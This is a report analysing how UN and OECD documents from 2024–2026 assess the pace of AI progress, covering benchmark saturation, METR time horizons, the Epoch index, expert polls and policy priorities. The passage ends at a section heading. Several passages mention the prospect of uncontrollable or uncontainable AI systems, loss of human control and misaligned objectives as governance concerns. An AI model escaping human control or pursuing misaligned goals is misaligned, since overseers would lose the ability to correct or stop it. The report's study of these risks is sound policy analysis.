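# UN and OECD assessments of how fast AI could advance

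## What the UN and OECD documents are and how the speed of AI progress is measured

Between September 2024 and July 2026, the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published six documents that bear on how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) may improve. Some address the question directly and project trends to 2030. Others discuss it briefly while making recommendations about institutions, funding or access to computing power. Many governments have few other sources to rely on. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

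### The two organisations and the standing of their documents

The UN is a forum of 193 states, nearly all those in the world, each with one vote in the General Assembly. The OECD is a group of 38 mostly rich countries that works through statistics, comparative studies and shared standards. Its AI work extends beyond its members because it now includes the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which governments launched as a separate initiative in 2020. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, acknowledges comments from the delegations of India and Saudi Arabia, which are not OECD members.

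The documents differ widely in authority. *Governing AI for Humanity* is the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of experts convened by the UN Secretary-General in October 2023. No government voted on its text. According to the UN's web page for the report (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024), there were more than 2,000 participants in the consultations and more than 250 written submissions. This wide consultation gives the seven recommendations political weight, but it was about governance and is weak evidence of a technical trend.

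Governments write General Assembly resolutions. Resolutions on subjects like AI do not legally bind states, but the Assembly can use them to create UN bodies and set their tasks. In August 2025, it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) through Resolution 79/325, after what Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, describes as negotiations between governments and broad consultations. Any statement about the speed of AI in such a resolution is one that diplomats could agree on, and they did not have to support it with data.

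The OECD's contributions are expert work with less official standing. The Expert Group on AI Futures, a group of outside specialists who advise the organisation, used research, discussion and a survey of its own members, according to meeting notes from the OECD (2024). The 2026 working paper opens with a warning that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or of OECD or GPAI member countries. The opinions in it are those of Hobbs and colleagues, and the OECD publishes such papers to prompt discussion. They offer scenarios (possible futures for use in planning) rather than predictions, and attach no probabilities to them.

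The Panel's report comes closest to a scientific assessment. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the Secretary-General called the Panel the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". No member has to endorse every point, and the text does not represent the views of the UN. The Panel also says its role is to inform policy without prescribing it, so members may tell governments what the evidence is but leave the choice of laws to those governments.

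These documents are not independent of one another. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. More important, the OECD authors and the Panel take their main trend lines from the same two research groups, METR and Epoch AI, so when both report similar rates of progress, neither independently confirms the other.

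### Four claims about speed

Someone who remarks that AI is moving fast may mean any of these:

- AI is already very capable. This is a claim about the level of ability on a given date. The OECD capability indicators, nine five-level scales that compare AI with human abilities, yield claims of this type.
- AI is improving quickly. This concerns the pace of progress, the amount of improvement per unit of time, and it takes at least two measurements on one scale.
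- The pace itself is rising. This is acceleration. It takes at least three measurements and in practice many more, because a noisy series has bends in it that mean nothing.
- AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. This is the AI research feedback loop, a claim about causes. Its extreme form goes by the name of an intelligence explosion.

AI progress can accelerate without a feedback loop, so evidence of acceleration does not by itself show that one exists. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It adds that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct results. Human researchers could have achieved all of this without help from AI.

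Showing a feedback loop would require measuring how much AI speeds up the people who build it. The trials that Hobbs and colleagues collect have conflicting results even for ordinary programming. In one group of trials, coding assistants raised developers' rate of finishing tasks by 26%. In another trial, experienced developers became about 20% slower but believed that the tools had sped them up. Both results concern tools that are now well out of date.

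### Benchmarks and saturation

Most claims about how capable AI is rest on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. A typical one is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The United Nations Panel reports that the best score on it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Scores this close to the maximum can't rise much further even if AI keeps improving, so the benchmark no longer separates a very good system from a better one. Researchers call this saturation.

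The lower end of the curve can also mislead. Hobbs and colleagues point out that designers usually pitch a new benchmark at the edge of what current systems can do. The makers of one reasoning test, for example, picked tasks on which language models had already done badly. Scores on most benchmarks therefore start low and climb, so a steep climb on one benchmark is weak evidence of how fast AI is advancing overall. Training data may also contain the answers, so that a model recalls them instead of working them out. And developers tend to make the fastest gains in abilities that are easy to score, because they can train directly on the score.

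### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI, proposed a different measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

To measure it, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times (for some tasks it has only estimates). It then runs an AI agent, a system that can use tools and act over many steps, six times on each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success changes with the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, that length is around 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Hobbs and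 colleagues give 26 minutes for the same model at an 80% success rate. Comparing a 50% figure from one document with an 80% figure from another would therefore introduce an error of about a factor of five.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate behind the horizon is an average, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs are messier.

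METR (2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, acknowledges that the estimates are very uncertain. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of November 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For computer use that depends on vision, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR (2026) still defends the slope, because the series runs from seconds to hours and an error of a factor of two at one point barely changes the long-run trend.

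That is a good defence of the estimated pace, but a weaker one of the estimated acceleration. The acceleration estimate depends on recent measurements, for which METR has few long tasks and lacks human timings for most of them. The same author concedes that if METR's guesses about the length of those tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

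### From doubling times to yearly growth

METR expresses pace as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/T)

Seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year. Four months gives 2^3, or 8 times. Both figures appear in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), seven months as the trend since 2019 and four as a possible faster rate in 2024. The Panel later wrote of a doubling "every four to seven months". That range sounds narrow, but the gap compounds:

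| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 6.6 months | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| 4.6 months | 6.1 times | 37 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |

A one-hour horizon would grow to 11 hours in two years at the slow end of the Panel's range and to 64 hours at the fast end. The 20-month row is METR's figure for autonomous driving, cited by Hobbs and colleagues, and it shows how far progress on one kind of task can lag behind progress on another. The 6.6-month and 4.6-month rows come from the United Nations Panel's chart of the time horizon before and after October 2024.

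Growth in a time horizon accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. Steady doubling also looks like acceleration on a chart drawn in hours, because each doubling adds more hours than the one before. Shortening the doubling time from 6.6 to 4.6 months raises the number of doublings per year by 43%. Epoch AI gives this increase as 40%, and the Panel gives it as "almost 50%" in the heading of its chart.

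### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models over a longer period than any single benchmark allows. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. Scores from models tested on several of the same benchmarks are used to work out which benchmarks are harder, and a model gets a higher index value by doing well on the hard ones.

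In the formula, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope sets how sharply the score changes around that point. The scale itself is a convention. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the group pins Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It makes no sense, then, to call GPT-5 15% more capable.

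For example, a rise from 140 to 150 points lifts the expected score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, from 25% to 72%. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A 10-point gain therefore takes about 15 months at the earlier pace and eight at the later one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method partly as a way to detect sudden accelerations like those some people expect from automated AI research. The paper's test assumes that the trend changes on a single date, but Epoch AI grants that real accelerations may be more gradual. The group also advises caution about index values from before 2023, which form part of the slower period in the comparison. A single index value can also hide differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*,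 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 without leading on software engineering.

### Development framing

Much of what UN bodies write about AI has little to do with these measures. It uses a development framing, which treats AI mainly as a matter of access, capacity, inequality and the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. This framing emphasizes how AI resources are distributed. For instance, the United Nations Panel reports that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China holds 15%. The proposed remedies are skills, data, infrastructure and a say in decisions about AI.

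Officials who worry mainly about the pace of progress ask how capable AI systems will be in two years and whether anyone will be able to control them. This concern is compatible with a concern for development, since rapid progress at the frontier also leaves poorer countries further behind, but the two compete for space in a negotiated text. A drafter can repeatedly call AI "rapid" in support of development without making any claim about speed that someone could later check against measurements.

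### The six documents by date

- September 2024: *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Advisory Body.
- November 2024: the OECD paper on future AI risks, benefits and policies, which came out of the work of the Expert Group on AI Futures.
- Mid-2025: the beta version of the OECD capability indicators.
- August 2025: General Assembly resolution 79/325, the mandate of the Panel and of the Global Dialogue, a UN meeting of governments and others on AI governance.
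- February 2026: *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD working paper with four scenarios.
- July 2026: the Panel's preliminary report.

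## The UN Advisory Body's 2024 report, Governing AI for Humanity

The Advisory Body released *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. It is the earliest of the six documents and contains the least measurement. The Secretary-General had asked the body how the world should govern AI, so the report discusses the speed of AI progress mainly as a reason to start governing it soon. The report matters here mostly for its proposal of a scientific panel, which governments took up in 2025, and for its poll of 348 experts on whether AI progress was about to speed up.

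### The members and what they agreed to

The 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity for 12 months from 26 October 2023, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The Secretary-General chose them from over 2,000 nominations (draft UN slides give 1,800 or more nominees from 128 countries). James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's state secretary for AI, co-chaired the group. The other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, as well as academics, officials and campaigners. Some of the people best placed to know how fast frontier AI was advancing therefore helped write the report, but it contains no company data on their models' progress.

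The advisory body's members wrote an interim report in under two months, consulted for five, and wrote the final report in under three. Besides consulting more than 2,000 people, they held 18 "deep dives" with over 500 experts, though the annex lists 19 sessions, on subjects such as education, agriculture, children and health. Three sessions dealt with peace and security. Only one dealt with the direction of the technology, and it also covered open-source AI. From that session the members concluded that the future of the technology was still open. Fewer and fewer companies might build ever larger models, or many developers might build small and medium-sized ones that work together. The members wrote their recommendations to make the more diverse outcome more likely, and did not estimate how fast either might arrive.

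The text represents "a majority consensus", and as in the Panel's later report, no member had to endorse every point. It includes no vote count or dissenting notes, so readers can't tell whether a given sentence had 39 supporters or 20. The report only occasionally shows a split. For example, it attributes to "some Advisory Body members" the view that personalised AI may mark an inflection point for human beings.

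### From the interim report to the final one

The interim report of December 2023 set out five principles: AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop together with data governance, be universal and involve many kinds of stakeholder, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals. The report also listed seven functions that international institutions could perform, ordered from those needing the least authority, such as horizon scanning and building scientific consensus, to those needing the most, such as setting norms and enforcing compliance.

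Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) notes that the principles did not change. The organisation, which works on human rights in digital policy, had closely supported the members throughout and welcomed their work as an opportunity for the UN to lead the coordination of AI governance. In the final report, the members turned the softer functions into concrete proposals for institutions and postponed the hardest ones.

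The Advisory Body also published several criticisms of its interim report. One was that it had not explained how companies' secrecy about training data, and the ways they obtain and use it, threaten people's rights and concentrate wealth. In response, it recommended a global framework on AI training data. The framework would partly address the criticism by setting common standards on where data comes from and helping local developers obtain it, but it would create no new rights for the people whose data companies use.

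Critics also said that support for inclusion needed action behind it. The members could point to their proposals for a fund and a training network. They estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. But their review of existing funds suggests that this money may be hard to raise. Private donors had given the UN's Joint SDG Fund $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of writing. Gifts of computing time may be easier to obtain than cash, and the members designed the fund to accept them.

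### Every statement about speed

The members used words like "accelerating", "pace" and "speed" throughout the report, for several different things. The main statements of the United Nations Advisory Body are these:

| Statement | What it is a claim about | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| AI's "accelerating development" concentrates power and wealth on a global scale | Acceleration, as a present fact | None |
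| "Fast, opaque and autonomous" systems challenge traditional regulation | How AI systems behave | None |
| The pace around advanced AI tests humanity's ability to respond in time | Pace of progress against pace of institutions | The poll of 348 experts |
| No one understands AI well enough to control its outputs fully or "predict its evolution" | Limits of control and forecasting | Unnamed "leading technical experts", on outputs only |
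| Generative AI will have transformative effects within this decade | Economic effects | Unnamed experts |
| There is a "high probability of technical breakthroughs" that will dramatically change AI models | Future jumps in technology | None |
| The technology could look drastically different in five years | A possibility | None |
| The members' own survey of AI governance would probably be out of date within months | Pace of policy | None |

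The claim that AI is accelerating is the strongest of these and has the weakest support. It appears as background in a sentence about power and wealth, and again in passages urging regulators to "keep pace with accelerating AI". The members gave no benchmark scores, doubling time or trend in computing power. The only quantity they charted year by year is the number of AI standards, which rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. The poll isn't evidence of acceleration either, because it covered expectations for the following 18 months rather than what had already happened.

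"Fast" in the second row seems to describe how quickly the systems operate. When software makes thousands of decisions before anyone can review one, a regulator needs audit tools and the power to halt the system. Rapid progress instead requires laws that can change, because the software on the market may no longer be the product that parliament debated. The members moved between the two meanings without saying so, and a reader could mistake a remark about automated decisions for evidence of rapid progress.

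Forecasters can extend a performance trend without knowing what produces it, as METR does with its time horizon, so an inability to "predict its evolution" doesn't follow from ignorance of AI's inner workings. The statement is a fair warning if it means that a trend can break for reasons nobody foresees. Read that way, it is consistent with the claim about breakthroughs, since people can expect surprises without knowing what they will be. But the members gave no date for the breakthroughs, so no later measurement could show that claim to be wrong. They didn't need a date, because they made the claim to explain why the UN needed a small, adaptable AI office.

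### Superintelligence and loss of control

The report does not use the term "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The members wrote instead of "general-purpose AI", meaning technology usable in many fields, whatever its level of ability. "Superintelligence" appears once, in quotation marks, among the developments that might one day justify an international agency, and the members add that today's systems do not have it.

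Loss of control, one of 14 harms in the poll, gets a little more space. The report suggests in a footnote that governments might debate banning "uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems", and it lists the prospect of such systems as another possible trigger for creating an agency. The members noted that some people they had consulted feared human extinction, and linked to the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on AI risk, but took no position themselves. They wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, so they concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks "based on science and grounded in fact".

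The Secretary-General had not limited the subject in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, António Guterres recalled that it was already clear when he set up the Advisory Body that AI came with immediate and long-term risks. The members' choice had some justification, because they needed most of a very mixed group to agree, and evidence about near-term harms was easier to find in 2024. But it meant that governments learned nothing about how likely the larger risks were or how soon they might arise. The members also left out the AI research feedback loop. Their discussion of AI in science covers proteins, drug development and astronomy, but not the use of AI to build better AI.

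### The Risk Global Pulse Check

The poll in Annex E is the closest the report comes to evidence about how fast AI could advance. The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024. The Office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's contacts, including participants in the deep dives, and added people from under-represented regions whom early respondents recommended. The Advisory Body reported 348 replies from 68 countries.

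The office asked respondents whether the "pace of technical change in AI (e.g. development / release of new models)" would accelerate or decelerate over the next 18 months compared with the last three months. In a second question, it asked the same about adoption and application.

| Expected change | Technical change | Adoption and application |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially accelerate | 30% | 34% |
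| Accelerate | 44% | 55% |
| Remain the same | 21% | 10% |
| Decelerate | 5% | 0% |
| Substantially decelerate | 0% | 0% |

Overall, 74% of respondents expected technical change to speed up and 89% expected faster adoption. Most of the 127 respondents who reported expertise in training or developing AI shared the expectation of faster technical change, though at a slightly lower rate than the rest (71% against 76%). They were more likely than the rest to expect faster adoption (94% against 87%).

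It is harder to tell what the experts believed from their answers. The baseline was a single quarter, roughly mid-February to mid-May 2024, so anyone who thought that quarter unusually quiet could have chosen "accelerate" because they expected a return to normal. The example in brackets encouraged people to count product launches, which can increase even while each new model improves less than the last. The "accelerate" option also specified no amount, so a respondent who expected 5% more progress a year and one who expected five times as much would have given the same answer, or at most neighbouring ones. The result is good evidence that few of these experts expected a slowdown before the end of 2025, but it doesn't show how fast they expected AI to advance.

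On harms, 71% were concerned or very concerned that existing or new harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the same 18 months. Half had become more concerned in the previous three months, and almost nobody less. The specific worries were mostly about what people do with AI:

- 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation.
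- 75% were concerned about the use of AI by states in armed conflict.
- 74% were concerned about inequality arising from who owns and controls AI.
- 72% were concerned about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors.
- 42% were concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, including loss of human control.
- 38% were concerned about unintended interactions between AI systems, such as flash crashes in markets.

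The last two were the only harms of the 14 that fewer than half of respondents were concerned about. The question covered only the next 18 months, so the other respondents did not necessarily think loss of control unlikely in the long run. Concern about autonomous actions was noticeably higher outside the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, than within it.

The members wrote in the main text that some experts expected agentic systems to be deployed in 2025. This statement is based on answers to a free-text question, in which one in six of those who were "very concerned" about unintended harms mentioned such systems as a likely source of surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. Since 16% of the sample were very concerned about autonomous actions and 11% about interactions between systems, one in six is only between nine and 16 people.

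The United Nations library record describes the poll as the most comprehensive global horizon-scanning exercise on AI risks to date. The claim is plausible for geographical reach, since the sample was almost evenly split between the Western European and Others Group (175 people) and everyone else (173). Of the respondents, 155 were women. But the sample was not random. The members did not report how many people they invited, so no one can calculate the response rate. Many respondents had already taken part in the Advisory Body's discussions or were recommended by other respondents. The United States supplied 72 respondents, more than the 63 from the whole Asia-Pacific region. Only about a third of respondents had built AI systems, which is a limitation for a question about technical change, though less so for one about harm.

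### The opportunity scan

The same office ran a companion survey, the opportunity scan in Annex F, from 9 to 21 August 2024. The office invited over 1,000 people, and 121 in 38 countries responded (about 12%). The 78 who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries also answered questions about those countries. The survey closed ten days before the deadline in the members' terms of reference, so it can't have had much influence on the recommendations.

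The office asked only about benefits. About 70% of respondents thought AI would likely have a major positive impact on scientific discovery in high- and upper-middle-income countries within three years, if it had not already, and 28% thought so for lower-middle- and low-income countries. The shares were 46% and 21% for progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, and around 40% thought a major impact in poorer countries was at least ten years away. Two in three expected AI to do nothing to reduce inequality within or between countries over the next three years.

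The two surveys can't be compared to show whether experts were more hopeful or afraid overall, because one group answered about harms over 18 months and a smaller group answered three months later about benefits over three years. Wording also affected the answers within the scan. Fewer people expected a major benefit when the office asked how much impact they expected in three years than when it asked by what date such a benefit was more likely than not. The members noted the discrepancy and tentatively attributed it to the phrase about likelihood.

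The scan adds to the question of speed by showing a gap between invention and use. In May, most of the experts expected faster technical change. They could still expect in August, without contradicting themselves, that the gains would reach poor countries a decade late. The members' case for action also starts from this gap.

### From missed uses to seven recommendations

*Governing AI for Humanity* counts "missed uses" among the dangers of AI, meaning the benefits that people forgo because they don't trust the technology or lack the skills, computing power, data or rules to use it well. Under this development framing, slow adoption is itself a harm.

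*Governing AI for Humanity* begins its case for international action with resources. Developing countries hosted none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters that the United Nations Advisory Body treated as capable of training large models. The report notes in a footnote that most such clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so the figure is a rough proxy. The members argued that markets would not close the gap, because investors follow profit. The countries that lacked resources were also largely absent from the forums where others were writing the rules for AI.

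To show this absence the members took seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement from the second (2024)

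Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were not party to any of the seven initiatives. They included 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group.

Only seven countries were party to all the initiatives, a figure that the United Nations' press release for the launch, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), gives alongside the 118. It is less informative than it looks, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, which has seven member countries, so no higher number was possible. The 118 is stronger evidence, although it depends on which initiatives were counted. The Advisory Body's members left out regional initiatives and three UN texts (a 2021 recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's education, science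 and culture agency, and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions) because they wanted to know whether anything outside the UN already served as a global forum.

They added two further gaps. Separate initiatives could split the world into incompatible sets of rules, and governments and companies often failed to carry out what they had promised. Seven recommendations follow:

1. An independent international scientific panel on AI.
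2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, for governments and others.
3. An AI standards exchange, where standards bodies, companies and civil society would compare definitions and look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network of training centres that share expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI, to "put a floor under the AI divide".
6. A global framework for AI training data.
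7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

This argument is weakest where it connects missed uses to international rules. In the opportunity scan, about 70 experts rated 13 barriers that keep poorer countries from benefiting from AI. Poor infrastructure rated highest, at 4.46 out of 5, followed by limited access to computing power at 4.44. A lack of international governance and standards rated lowest, at 3.71. The members could fairly reply that 3.71 is still close to "important", and that the network and the fund address some of the highest-rated barriers.

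The scientific panel is the recommendation that bears most directly on the pace of progress. The members thought that the speed of the field made hype hard to tell from reality, and that the confusion favoured large AI companies over everyone else. They proposed a panel of 30 to 50 experts, with an initial term of three to five years, that would gather and explain research without necessarily doing its own. It would issue three products:

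- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, including where scientists agree on technology trends
- quarterly digests of research on how AI could help to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks or serious gaps in governance

Under this schedule, governments would receive reports on AI and development four times a year and a report on the general state of AI once a year. The members included ad hoc reports to keep up with fast change, since a panel that published only annually could miss several generations of models.

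### The case for an international AI agency

The terms of reference had said that the final report might go further, with detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. The members considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided not to recommend it for now. In their view, nobody had yet made the case for such powers, and governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. People who commented on the interim report had also pointed out that states would first have to agree on treaty obligations for an agency to enforce.

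Some of the organisations that the United Nations Advisory Body consulted wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The members answer them best when discussing the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency rests on a bargain in which states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and promise in return not to build weapons. Inspectors can check that promise because nuclear materials are specific, scarce and mostly under state control. AI has no equivalent material, companies hold much of the capability, and a weapon made with AI can be cheap and easy to hide. The members also found looser models, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which is not based on a treaty and works by damaging the reputation of countries that tolerate money-laundering.

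They did name developments that could justify an agency:

- the prospect of someone developing uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that no one can trace back to a human, a company or a state
- signs that AI systems have qualities that suggest the emergence of "superintelligence"

The members gave no test for any of these. They did not say what would count as a sign of superintelligence, or how sure anyone should be that a system was uncontrollable before governments began to negotiate. Precedent suggests that the negotiations could be slow. The members traced the ban on chemical weapons from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a span of 94 years.

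*Governing AI for Humanity* warns that, given the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems, waiting for a threat to emerge may mean that any response comes too late. Yet it recommends holding off on creating an agency. It argues that continued scientific assessment and dialogue would keep the world from being surprised, and that governments could set these up immediately, whereas an agency without political support would never open. This argument holds only if the warning comes early enough to leave time for a treaty. That depends on the pace of AI progress, for which the Advisory Body's members had no figure.

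*Governing AI for Humanity* suggests that the panel could monitor the thresholds by commissioning research on them as part of its quarterly digests, a series designed for the Sustainable Development Goals. Member states would decide whether to begin a formal process.

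## The OECD expert group's 2024 assessment of future AI risks and benefits

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* came out on 14 November 2024, eight weeks after the Advisory Body's report. It sets out ten benefits of AI, ten risks and ten policy actions as priorities for governments, based on research and advice from the Expert Group on AI Futures. Unlike the Advisory Body, this group focused mainly on the future of the technology, and its members repeatedly discussed the pace of progress. But the survey behind the priorities covered how important each item was, not when it might happen.

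### The members and how the OECD chose them

The group followed earlier OECD work on the long-term direction of AI. In October 2022, experts discussing future risks agreed that a likely milestone towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come from systems that combine foundation models, which learn from vast amounts of unlabelled data, with reinforcement learning (OECD, 2023). Their judgement about direction has held up well, since heavier use of reinforcement learning roughly coincided with the faster progress that Epoch AI found after April 2024.

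The OECD's *Summary Expert Forum on Generative AI and AI Foresight* (2023) names the three co-chairs, whom the organisation announced in April 2023. They were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official.

By its first meeting, on 13 July 2023, the group had 54 members, about a third of them women, from at least 21 countries (OECD, 2023). Attendees included Yoshua Bengio, employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the philosopher Toby Ord, a policy analyst from the digital-rights group Access Now, and officials from the United Kingdom, Japan, Israel and the European Commission. A year later the group had more than 65 members.

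In its launch post for the group, the OECD said it looked for members who differed in gender, geography, expertise and their positions on current debates about AI. This was a good way to get a proper argument. It also means that the group's average opinion depends partly on the mix of people the OECD picked, so it is a poor estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

The members met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without revealing who said it. People from companies and ministries can then speak more freely, but readers of the published summaries can't tell whether a doubt about AGI came from a computer scientist or a lawyer, or how many people "several members" refers to.

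### From 131 candidates to 30 priorities

The OECD (2024) explained its survey in the summary of the group's second meeting, held in September 2023. With the later steps added, the process went as follows:

1. OECD staff collected possible items from their own research, earlier events and members' suggestions. Members then checked the draft list. This produced 131 candidates: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions.
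2. From August 2023, members rated every item from 0 to 10 on importance and again on actionability. A complete reply therefore took 262 ratings, and some members complained about the length.
3. Staff calculated the variance of the ratings for each item, as a measure of how far members disagreed.
4. Staff placed the items on a chart with importance on one axis and actionability on the other.
5. They took the most important 20% of items, kept those in the upper half for actionability, and used them to describe desirable and undesirable futures for a scenario exercise in November 2023.
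6. By June 2024 the list had changed slightly, to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. A draft report gave priority to the ten most important of each and looked for gaps in what governments were already doing.

"Importance" meant how important it was for governments to focus on an item. The OECD told members to weigh the size of the possible effects and their probability. A rating of 4 meant a somewhat important issue, 8 meant one of the most important issues, and 10 meant the most important of all.

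"Actionability" meant how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make if they had the political will. A rating of 10 meant near certainty that those countries could, on their own, avert almost all of a risk or obtain almost all of a benefit. The OECD suggested that expert group members think 10 to 20 years ahead.

The two ratings together put each item in one of four groups:

| | High actionability | Low actionability |
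|---|---|---|
| High importance | Policy opportunities | Heightened attention needed |
| Low importance | Nice to haves | Not high priority |

Members feared that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority. A risk that governments can barely influence may still deserve a great deal of research, and OECD staff promised to explain the difference.

The meeting summary contains neither the scores nor the number of respondents. Replies that arrived after the meeting changed the early results, so the OECD held the figures back for later publications.

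Nearly half of the benefits made the final top ten, compared with about a quarter of the risks and fewer than one in six of the policy options. A middling benefit could therefore make the list while a fairly serious risk missed it. In the early results, members gave somewhat more importance to risks than to benefits, a difference that the equal-length lists don't show. Some members suspected that people were favouring topics they already understood, such as AI safety.

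### The priorities

The OECD's own summary of the paper, OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, sets out the three lists:

- **Benefits:** faster scientific breakthroughs; economic growth and productivity; less poverty and inequality; help with global challenges such as climate change; better decisions and forecasts; better production and distribution of information; improved healthcare and education; better jobs; empowered citizens and civil society; and more transparent and accountable institutions.
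- **Risks:** sophisticated cyberattacks; manipulation and disinformation; competitive races; misaligned objectives; excessive concentration of power; accidents in critical systems; invasive surveillance; governments unable to keep up; AI systems that no one can explain or hold anyone accountable for; and worse inequality.
- **Policy actions:** clear rules, especially on liability; bans or limits on harmful uses; disclosure by developers; risk management throughout a system's life; measures to reduce racing; investment in AI safety research; preparing workers; empowering civil society; preventing excessive concentration of power; and policies aimed at particular benefits.

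Inequality appears on two of these lists, as something AI might reduce and as something it might worsen. The two entries are compatible because the lists describe possibilities that depend on policy, not predictions.

The OECD also calls the ten risks "present today", although they come from work on AI's future. Several clearly are present. Criminals can use existing AI to write convincing phishing messages, and software trained on past hiring decisions can repeat the discrimination in them. So a risk's inclusion on the list does not show that members expected AI to advance quickly.

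The economic growth estimates that the OECD cites depend more on how fast AI advances. They range from a 1–7% rise in global GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if someone creates AGI. Some members of the expert group doubted that AGI was a coherent idea. Spread over ten years, a 7% gain is about 0.7% a year. A tenfold increase would require growth of about 8% a year for 30 years, or 4.7% a year for 50.

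### Three risks that depend on speed

#### Competitive races

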